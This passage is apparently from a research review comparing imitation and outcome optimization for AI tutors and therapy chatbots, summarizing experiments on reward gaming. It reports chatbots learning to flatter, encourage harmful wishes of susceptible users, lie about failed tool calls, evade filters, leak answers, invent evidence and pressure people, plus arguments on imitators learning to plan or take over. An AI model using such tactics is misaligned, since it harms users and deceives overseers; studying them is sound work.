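Personalization is worthwhile only if different people need different things, so it depends on comparisons like the one in the last row. Such a comparison takes four times as many people as finding an average effect of the same size. In the Taipei trial, for example, the beginners' advantage over experienced students was 0.25 standard deviations, larger than the trial's main effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = .066).

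A company with millions of users could reach these numbers, and a learning algorithm can use small improvements before they are proven. But the users would have to take comparable exams, and each round of learning would last a school term. The Taipei algorithm avoided this wait by adapting to attempts it could count within minutes, and the exam served only as a final check.

Few tutoring studies include even that check. In their audit of 88 studies, Adak and colleagues found that 10 measured learning in real people, and only one of those measured whether it lasted or carried over to new material. They warn that these are not failure rates, since many of the studies were designed to test a component, such as a simulated student. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured human learning. There is also little evidence on adaptation, since only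 14 of the 88 tutors used an estimate of the learner's state to change what they did next.

### Showing practitioners the results

Outcome data can also improve adaptation without serving as a reward. *From Theory to Practice* (Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) summarizes more than 50 studies in which therapists received regular reports on their patients' progress. Patients did better by about 0.15 standard deviations, the same figure as in Taipei. For patients at risk of doing badly, the benefit rose to between 0.36 and 0.53 when therapists also got tools for identifying the problem and choosing a response. This suggests that therapists without such reports adapt less well than they could, and that a model that copied them would have the same weakness.

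Developers could record practitioners who regularly see measurements of how each person is doing. At Trier University's clinic, the Trier Treatment Navigator tracks patients' questionnaire scores and makes recommendations, and the therapist decides what to do with them. If developers recorded these therapists' messages along with the scores and recommendations on their screens, a model could learn what therapists say when a patient stops improving. The scores would be part of the situation s, and the imitation loss would still not reward the model for raising them. An AI tutor could learn in the same way from teachers who see each student's latest unassisted quiz before they write. The model would adapt only as well as the people it copied, and Lutz and colleagues note that the benefits of feedback depend on how much therapists use it.

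## Which outcomes can be gamed

Some outcomes are riskier to reward a model for than others. A model games a measure when it raises the score without doing the good the score is meant to measure. For example, a tutor can get a thumbs-up from a student by flattering her, but flattery won't help the student pass an algebra exam. The table lists four kinds of measure, roughly from the easiest to game to the hardest.

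| Measure | In tutoring | In therapy | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the time | Thumbs-up after a reply | Thumbs-up after a reply | Agree, flatter, hand over the answer |
| The person's own later report | "How much have you learned this term?" | Symptom questionnaire after eight weeks | Persuade the person that they have improved |
| An observer's rating | A teacher grades the transcript | A clinician interviews the client | Produce whatever the observer looks for |
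| Performance on an unassisted test | The June exam | A client who fears lifts rides one alone | Drill the usual questions |

A model can win a person's approval just by giving a reply that pleases them. The person's later report is harder to game because it also depends on what they have found out since. Observer reports and tests are also harder to game, because the model hasn't been talking to the observer, and the person can pass the test only by doing something they couldn't do before.

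The order is only a tendency. An observer who judges one message on the spot may be easier to fool than a person looking back after a year. Outcomes in therapy are easier to game than those in tutoring, because many of the usual ones, including the depression questionnaire in the Therabot trial, are the client's own reports.

### Approval at the time

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test conversations. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot towards the top sixteenth and away from the bottom sixteenth.

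In the therapy-like conversations, a user described a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported the temptation. The chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

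Most real clients would not reward such a reply, so the researchers also trained models on mixed populations of users. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

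Such a small minority is enough because training optimizes the model's reply to each situation separately. If the model couldn't tell users apart, encouraging a gambler would raise total approval only if the extra approval from each susceptible user were more than 49 times the approval lost with each of the others (0.98 / 0.02). If the conversation shows which kind of user is present, the model can encourage only the susceptible ones and lose no approval from the rest. The cue can be arbitrary. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the model learned to target them when the only sign was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to infer the type from the user's next message, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest.

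Two remedies worked only in part:

- **More safety training.** The researchers mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering.** Another model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in one task it made the harm subtler. The chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Without the filter, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip. The filter could see the failed booking, and its instructions said that hiding errors was deception.

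When the researchers had models reason in writing before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. A developer who searched that reasoning for an admission of bad intent would seldom have found one.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would respond, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would teach a model such things. It shows that training can find a rare weakness if one exists. The flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 suggests that real thumbs-up ratings can have a similar effect. The model learned this behavior from conversations in which only one or two turns counted, so a short horizon doesn't prevent it when the reward is approval. Attempts to train over as many as ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

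Developers still have commercial reasons to use approval. *Position* (2026), an argument for optimizing language models for well-being, points out that retention goals and usage-based pricing favour satisfying, low-friction conversations, and that companies rarely measure longer-term results.

### Rating after the consequences

Asking people later should help if the model misled them about something they have since discovered. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant can see the features of the three televisions on offer, so she has to ask.

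The researchers trained two versions of the assistant, using a language model as the customer. One version learned from ratings the simulated customer gave at the end of the chat, and the other from ratings given after she found out whether the purchase met her requirement. Buying nothing counted as a utility of 0 and buying an unsuitable item as −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

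With Llama-2-7B as the assistant, training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. Training on the later ratings produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a utility of +0.18. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that products had the required feature, while the one trained on later ratings admitted that none did.

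The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants at the end of the chat, and a difference appeared only when they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that delay can reduce gaming, although the delay was only a few minutes and participants chose from set questions with prewritten answers.

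A customer who rates immediately has to imagine how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can distort what she imagines. If a separate simulation supplies the outcome without reading the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The protection therefore comes from how the outcome is supplied, rather than from the delay itself. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Utility was still +0.12 when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes.

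Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where γ again discounts the future. For a shopper, one step may be enough. For a therapy client whose benefits count 1% less with each day of delay (γ = 0.99), a rating after 30 days could miss as much as 73% of what is at stake. A rating after a year could miss about 2.5%.

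This result assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, and the experiment fits that assumption. Nothing the assistant says can change whether the television has 8K resolution. But a chatbot that talks with a client for eight weeks could influence how the client answers a questionnaire at the end. Similarly, a tutor that pressures a student into saying she has improved could still affect what she says in June.

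People can also report only what they find out. In the human study, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't complain that the assistant had talked them out of a suitable television. A coach who discourages a client from applying for a job is protected from complaints in the same way, because the client never learns whether he would have got it.

### Observers

Ratings from an outside observer avoid some of these problems. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses as it can a user's. It can only use tricks that work on raters in general.

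Observers find it hard to judge whether a message will help. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) asked two university students to rank three tutor replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. Over 50 cases, the agreement between their rankings was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. Their scores for teaching quality correlated at only 0.15. More raters would average out the noise, but not the preferences that raters share, such as a liking for long, encouraging replies.

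*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), a paper on simulating students, cites a benchmark on which AI judges became much less accurate as the interactions they judged grew longer. This is a serious weakness for tutoring and therapy, where each message can look fine even as the messages together make someone dependent. A human clinician can ask the client about the whole series of conversations, but relies largely on the client's account, which the chatbot may have shaped.

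### Tests, and what counts as unassisted

A test is much harder to game, provided that the person really takes it alone. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, show what can happen otherwise. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another language model on 10,000 mathematics problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and AI judges checked whether the tutor had taught properly instead of giving away the solution. The reward was

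share of attempts solved − λ if any judge objected,

where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

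With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. The reward encouraged this because the student was retrying the same problem and could still see the whole conversation. If the judges catch every leak, leaking increases the reward only when it raises the student's solve rate by more than the penalty, λ. The solve rate can't rise by more than 1, so a λ above 1 should stop leaking altogether. Some leaks remained at a λ of 1.5, which suggests that the judges missed some or that training hadn't fully removed the behavior.

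As the penalty increased, leaking and the solve rate both fell, though unevenly. The solve rate dropped 15 points between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5, but the tutor may not have taught less, since much of the original rise probably came from copying. The tutor trained with the heaviest penalty still raised the solve rate more than the untrained model did, and it leaked far less. Optimizing an imperfect outcome with a check on conduct therefore improved both measures, at least with this simulated student.

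A follow-up, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), made the test more like a real exam. The student had to solve a new variant of the problem and could see only their own messages from the conversation, not the tutor's. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, so going from 40% to 70% correct counted as 0.5. Giving away the solution no longer raised this score but didn't lower it either, so a tutor trained without any rule against it still did so in 61% of conversations. Stopping this required a fixed penalty for handing over solutions.

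Handing students the answers would probably lower their scores on a real exam, as it did for the high-school students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4. But the simulated student's weights never change, so being given answers can't weaken its skills.

Training on this test more than doubled how often the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning, but it also stopped the tutor from gradually withdrawing help and assigning independent work. Those practices help students over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A reward based on the June exam would cover the whole course, but it still wouldn't measure whether the student could solve equations in September.

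A tutor can also raise a student's measured performance by asking easier questions. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a tutor partly on the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct. That chance was 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.45 for the human tutors in the data and 0.49 for GPT-4o, mainly because the trained tutor set more manageable tasks. In one conversation about profit on strawberries, the human tutor told the student to try again, while the trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. Breaking a problem down is often good teaching, but rewarding a tutor only for correct answers gives it no incentive to make the questions hard again. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using signs of long-term change in users' messages, such as a loss of skills, as training feedback. Easier questions could distort that feedback too, by making a student look more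 skilled.

An independent examiner closes this loophole, but the tutor can still teach to the test. If students only ever have to solve for x on the exam, and never have to set up an equation from a word problem, the tutor has no incentive to teach the second skill. Examiners can counter this by varying the questions and testing again months later, but the feedback is then slower and noisier.

Even a perfect test would not rule out manipulation. If an AI tutor gets a student to learn more algebra by telling her that only slow people need hints, training on her exam score rewards the insult, even if the score is accurate. A developer who uses tests to avoid rewarding fake benefits still needs another safeguard against manipulation that produces real ones.

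### Flaws in simulated people

All these tutoring experiments used simulated students, and Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can learn to exploit a simulator's flaws without anyone noticing. For example, a simulated student might understand every explanation the first time, so a tutor trained on it would never learn to explain anything twice.

The simulator's flaws matter most where it scores too generously. *To Align Long, Plan Short* cites a finding that errors among a reward's highest scores do the most harm. This makes sense because training moves the model towards whatever scores highest. A simulator can be accurate about ordinary teaching and still fail badly once a tutor finds a strange message that it overrates.

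Better simulators help. *StudentSim* (2026) compared two simulated chess students, one trained to respond as students do and the other GPT-5.4 instructed to play a student. Using the trained simulator as the reward produced the better tutor, and a study with people confirmed the gains. Macina and colleagues instead used a weak model without telling it to act confused, so that its errors were real. Neither approach would reproduce a teenager who is tired of mathematics, and a simulated therapy client's recovery is weak evidence that a real client would recover.

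### When the person's standards change

The later reports in the shopping experiment worked because the customer wanted the same television throughout. Therapy and coaching often aim to change what people want, which raises the question of whose judgment should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers that a developer could use as training objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
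|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Changing the person can pay off later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Any change that the person comes to approve of is allowed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still cause unwanted change |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | No credit for helping people develop further, and can still cause unwanted change |
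| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the present act only | Allows flattery and clickbait, and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One judgment that the developer picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and it can still cause unwanted change |
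| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often leaves only doing nothing |

ParetoUD builds on the "unambiguous desirability" test. It chooses a policy that passes the test, and any other passing policy that would be better for one possible version of the person would be worse for another.

Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he believed in them, and an AI shows him three. The total score is −300 by his initial judgment, +100 if he judges each theory as he sees it, and +300 by his final judgment. Using his final judgment rewards the AI for converting him, starting with the first theory. Asking people later can therefore make gaming worse than asking them at the time. Delay helps when it lets people discover facts that the model hid, but it hurts when the model has changed what they value in the meantime.

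Relying on the initial judgment instead works poorly in therapy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a client, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his judgments at that point would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Using the person's initial judgment doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximizes his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him writing poetry after he has come to hate that life.

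An exam is the closest match to a privileged reward. Somebody decides in advance that solving equations is good, and the student's changing opinions don't affect her score. Few people would object to that choice for algebra. But no examiner can set a similar test for whether a client should forgive her brother, and a therapist who scored clients on it would be imposing an answer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best objective when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in ways they find acceptable without a theory of which objective is best. A good therapist can help Charlie question his thinking without deciding for him what he should want. In doing so she uses some judgment that the eight objectives fail to capture, so there is reason to keep learning from practitioners even where their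 results could be better.

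## Whether imitation or optimization learns manipulation more readily

A direct test would be to train one AI therapist by imitation and another on symptom scores, then count how often each manipulates its clients. The closest existing comparison comes from politics, where the outcome is a change in opinion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with language models about political issues.

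### Copying persuasive dialogues and choosing persuasive replies

Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot assigned to move them towards a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

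In one experiment with 27,605 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues tested imitation and optimization on a small and a large Llama model. For imitation, they fine-tuned the models on 9,270 highly persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. For optimization, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. The chatbot then drafted 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

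| Method | Change in persuasion (points out of 100) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing the best of 12 replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |

The models moved people by 7.3 points without either method, so choosing among replies made them about a third more persuasive. It helped less with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, adding 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that those models' drafts may have been too similar to leave much choice.

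The results fit the argument for imitation, since only the optimized chatbots became more persuasive and less accurate. But the imitators copied dialogues written by AI models, not human experts. Their accuracy may have improved because better-informed models wrote many of the dialogues and Llama picked up their habits. Copying human experts might also have made the chatbots less persuasive, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than they are in written conversation.

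The researchers had also chosen the dialogues for their results, so this was success-filtered imitation, which includes some optimization. That makes the lack of any clear gain in persuasion more reassuring than the same result from plain imitation would be.

The optimized chatbots were only mildly optimized. The reward model chose among replies that the chatbot already produced, and no reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely next time. In the running example, suppose the tutor drafts 12 messages, each with the practitioners' 1% chance of pressuring the student, and sends the one that scores highest on self-reported progress. The chance that at least one draft pressures the student is 1 − 0.99¹², so pressure rises from 1% of messages to about 11%. Reinforcement learning would take it to 100%. Hackenburg and colleagues think their procedure probably understates what a reward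 model can do, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

### False claims and manipulation

A chatbot can become less accurate without becoming more manipulative. It can get a date wrong without that error persuading anyone, and it can frighten someone with true statistics. Manipulation by deception requires the false claim to help persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims didn't help. When they told the large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

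The number of claims did predict persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and choosing among replies added 1.15 such claims per conversation. Chatbots that made more factual claims apparently also got more of them wrong. People still came away misinformed, which is a harm, but on this reading the optimization mainly taught the chatbots to argue with more evidence.

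Newer models may be able to make many claims per message without losing accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the UK experiments, and 95.7% of them were rated accurate. That was a single model, so others may still lose accuracy as they make more claims.

Personalization had little effect in the UK experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party as well. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. This is only limited evidence that chatbots can't exploit people's individual weaknesses, because age and party reveal little about what a person is ashamed of. A therapy client may spend months telling a chatbot about that. *Evaluating Language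 Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies of personalization have conflicting results and that research on AI persuasion has mostly concerned public policy, with samples from the US and UK.

A later experiment reverses the ranking of the two methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on persuasive arguments made its texts shift readers' attitudes by a further 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, then added only 0.03.

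So imitation can make a model more persuasive. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive texts. Some of the improvement may have come from making it sound less like those websites. They built the preference pairs from the same arguments that the model had already been trained to imitate, so preference optimization added little new information. This training also didn't test new messages on people, as reinforcement learning on their reactions would. The experiment measured how much opinions changed, not whether the texts were honest, so it is evidence about persuasion more than manipulation.

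### Reinforcement learning on a change of belief

Stronger optimization has produced much clearer manipulation, at least with simulated people. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a model invented some. A larger language model played the juror and stated its probability of convicting after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

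final probability of convicting − initial probability of convicting.

The model that played the juror also checked each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers counted 11 of them as misaligned, including giving false information, making threats, impersonating an authority and pressing someone to change their belief. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of different misaligned strategies per case had risen by more than 25%. When the juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to inventing more than six. They also began using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which resembles the tutor's pressure in the running example.

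After training, the models also invented more facts outside the courtroom, when tested as house sellers and as nutritionists who had to persuade a patient to improve their energy levels. The nutritionist's role is much closer to an AI coach's than the prosecutor's is, and the models had not been rewarded for anything they said in it.

In 8,800 conversations, misrepresentation, pressure on beliefs and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes. A reward for changing someone's mind doesn't distinguish between these strategies, so the model can learn whichever effective one is easiest to find.

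Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models false claims the models had invented and asked whether each was a fact of the case. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same false claims as true, and they made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor. The researchers then trained them to recognize such claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Misleading a therapy client is no less harmful when the chatbot can't recognize that its claims are false. A developer who tests only whether a model can tell true from false would also miss the misaligned strategies that remain when it can.

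In the same experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned models to imitate 614 conversations without misaligned strategies and gave them a written guide to which strategies were acceptable. This lowered the number of misaligned strategies per case by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and on who had written the conversations. Reinforcement learning on the juror's belief then undid most of the improvement. The models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning but still used them in their messages. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better. It cut the number of these strategies by more than half, though the models were less persuasive.

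The main reason for caution is that the juror was simulated. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive with real people in the UK, whereas invention went with larger changes in the simulated juror's beliefs. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that a simulated customer who doesn't resist sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. A model trained with real people might therefore learn to invent less, but it would still learn whatever tactics worked on them, as GPT‑4o learned to flatter from real users' thumbs-up ratings.

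Reinforcement learning can make a model more or less honest, depending on the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used it to make models deceive less, including in the roles of house seller and nutritionist. For an AI tutor or therapist, the usual difficulty is that developers can measure the outcome more easily than honesty.

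### What a faithful copy inherits

A model trained by imitation can learn to manipulate people without being rewarded for it, because some of the practitioners it copies do so. In the running example, practitioners pressure a student in 1% of messages, and a perfect copy does the same. Over a course of 200 messages, a student has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of being pressured at least once. If practitioners mostly pressure insecure students, the copy will learn to pick out those students too. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to target susceptible people from the approval of simulated users, but a model could also learn this from examples of practitioners doing it.

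Lowering the sampling temperature removes manipulation that is unusual in a given situation but makes manipulation that is normal there more frequent. Suppose 60% of therapists exaggerate the risk of relapse when clients say they are thinking of stopping therapy. A model trained to imitate them will exaggerate to every such client at a temperature near 0. Removing the habit requires someone to recognize it as manipulation, which is hard for people who were trained to exaggerate in this way.

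Even so, nothing in plain imitation trains the model to exaggerate more than the therapists do, and a developer can estimate in advance how much it will exaggerate by reading the demonstrations.

### Whether a copy of a planner makes its own plans

Reading the demonstrations would not be enough if the model learned something they don't show. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes how this could happen. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a model that predicts those decisions well will probably learn to plan. It is unlikely to learn exactly the same planning process, and the one it learns might be dangerous. For example, a person might plan over a limited period while the model learns to plan without that limit.

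For a tutor, the missing limit could be moral, since recorded lessons rarely show the lies that teachers decide not to tell. A model might learn that the goal is to make students confident, and then lie to a student about her progress when she is about to give up.

Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered and listed reasons why it might not. Small errors in copying may be harmless, and developers could choose kinds of models that are unlikely to plan. The person may also know things the model doesn't, in which case what the model learns may look very different from the person's planning. A commenter on the post argued that a program trained to tell the imitator from the human would notice if the imitator tried something the human never would. Krueger replied that developers were unlikely to achieve such close imitation in practice, at least on a deadline.

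Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's argument as a reason to expect human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept its extinction, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be imitating humans very poorly. They add that a model has to explain all of its training data. A model that acts like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few is more complicated than one that always acts like a human, and the data don't support the added complexity. Human planning is also easy to tell from perfect planning, because people are a bit lazy and never take over the world to make sure they complete an ordinary task.

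This reasoning does not carry over to manipulation, because people manipulate each other all the time. A tutor that tells a student only slow people need hints is accurately imitating some teachers. An earlier theorem has the same limit. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. That condition holds for human extinction but not for pressure at some point in a course of 200 messages, since the practitioners themselves would pressure 87% of students.

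The argument is much stronger against a large increase in manipulation than against a small one. If the tutor pressured students in half of its messages, it would be easy to distinguish from the practitioners, and its imitation loss would roughly double, from about 0.65 to 1.29. But pressuring them in 2% of messages instead of the practitioners' 1% would add only 0.003 to the loss. Training would still push against this smaller error, but so weakly that ordinary copying errors could hide it.

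A planner could avoid even the larger penalty if it imitated perfectly during training and pursued its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely. During training, the planner's only useful contribution would be to allow the imitation to proceed, and a much simpler mechanism could do that equally well. Further training should therefore gradually remove the planner. They admit that this depends on the network's design and don't consider the argument conclusive.

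Another weakness is that the record shows only what people did with the opportunities they had. A human tutor may be honest partly because she would be embarrassed if a parent overheard her lying. No recorded teacher has taught a million students in private, as an AI tutor might, so the human tutor's messages don't show how she would have behaved in that situation. An AI tutor that copies her will probably still be honest in most cases, since an honest message is what she would most likely have written. Imitation gives less assurance when the temptation is new, for example if the AI tutor could keep a lonely student talking all night.

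### Filtering by success

Developers may also bring optimization into imitation without noticing. Suppose a company records its tutor's conversations, keeps the ones that went well, fine-tunes the tutor on them and repeats this every month. Each round uses only the imitation loss. In the running example, let the company keep each message with a probability equal to its score on self-reported progress, r(a). The next version of the tutor then follows

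π_new(a) = π(a)·r(a) / [the sum of π(b)·r(b) over all acts b].

In the first round, hints have a weight of 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.420, answers 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.145 and pressure 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The total is 0.574, so pressure rises from 1% to 0.009/0.574, or 1.6%. Each round multiplies the odds of pressure relative to a hint by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so ten rounds multiply them by about 58.

| Rounds of filtering | Hint | Answer | Pressure | Average exam score |
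|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 73% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 78% | 13% | 8.5% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 53% | 4% | 44% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.41 |

For the first five rounds, students' scores improve even on the unassisted exam, because the tutor replaces answers with hints faster than it replaces hints with pressure. A company that checked exam results at that point would have good reason to continue. By the tenth round, students do worse on the exam than they did at the start.

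*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of procedure as reinforcement learning. It proves that repeatedly fitting a policy to its own actions, weighted by the reward that followed, leads to the best-scoring policy, provided the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Fine-tuning on successes is therefore imitation only in its first rounds, and with enough rounds it reaches the same result as outcome optimization. If the company filtered by exam scores instead, ten rounds would bring hints to 99.8% and almost eliminate pressure.

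The calculation may also explain why imitating persuasive dialogues had little effect in the UK experiment. One round of filtering raises the tutor's average self-reported progress only from 0.574 to 0.579, while choosing the best of 12 drafts raises it to 0.634. The comparison is loose, because the UK researchers filtered whole dialogues, and these came from other models. Still, it implies that a harmless first round of filtering is only weak evidence that ten rounds would be harmless.

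*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a single round on language models. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the versions the majority preferred and the reasoning that preceded them. The table shows how often another model detected harmful content before and after this training. The researchers checked that model's judgments against people's.

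| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |
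| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small, as expected from the tutor example after one round. The exception was Llama, so filtering by popularity evidently doesn't always favour falsehood. Its posts contained less disinformation after training, even though the simulated audience liked them better.

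Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by more than the filter can explain. Choosing one of two versions can at most double how often a rare feature appears in the training texts, because the winner can have the feature only if at least one version did. The filter could therefore have raised the rate from 1.66% to about 3.3% in the texts Qwen copied, but after training, 3.97% of Qwen's posts contained disinformation. Qwen may have learned a livelier style with more specific figures from the winning posts, and then made up some of the figures. If so, reading the selected examples would not have revealed the full problem.

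Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches also rose by more than half after training, but the pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. Across 1,024 products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, so the increase may mean little. The strongest evidence that such training works on people comes from a version of Llama that had also learned to predict the simulated customers' comments. Human participants judged which product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they preferred this model's to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the model had become better at selling, but not whether its false claims were the reason.

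*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a more mixed result for fine-tuning on selected dialogues. The untrained model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Selecting dialogues for good business outcomes did not clearly raise that rate, although the estimates were up to 8 points higher. Selecting for honest outcomes lowered it to 40%. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on dialogues selected with a deception score, and in one test condition the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%. The increase was almost the same whether the score was meant to favour the business or honesty, so it seems to come from the dialogues themselves. A developer who only counted lies before and after training could have missed that the lies succeeded nearly twice as often.

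## Combining imitation with limited optimization

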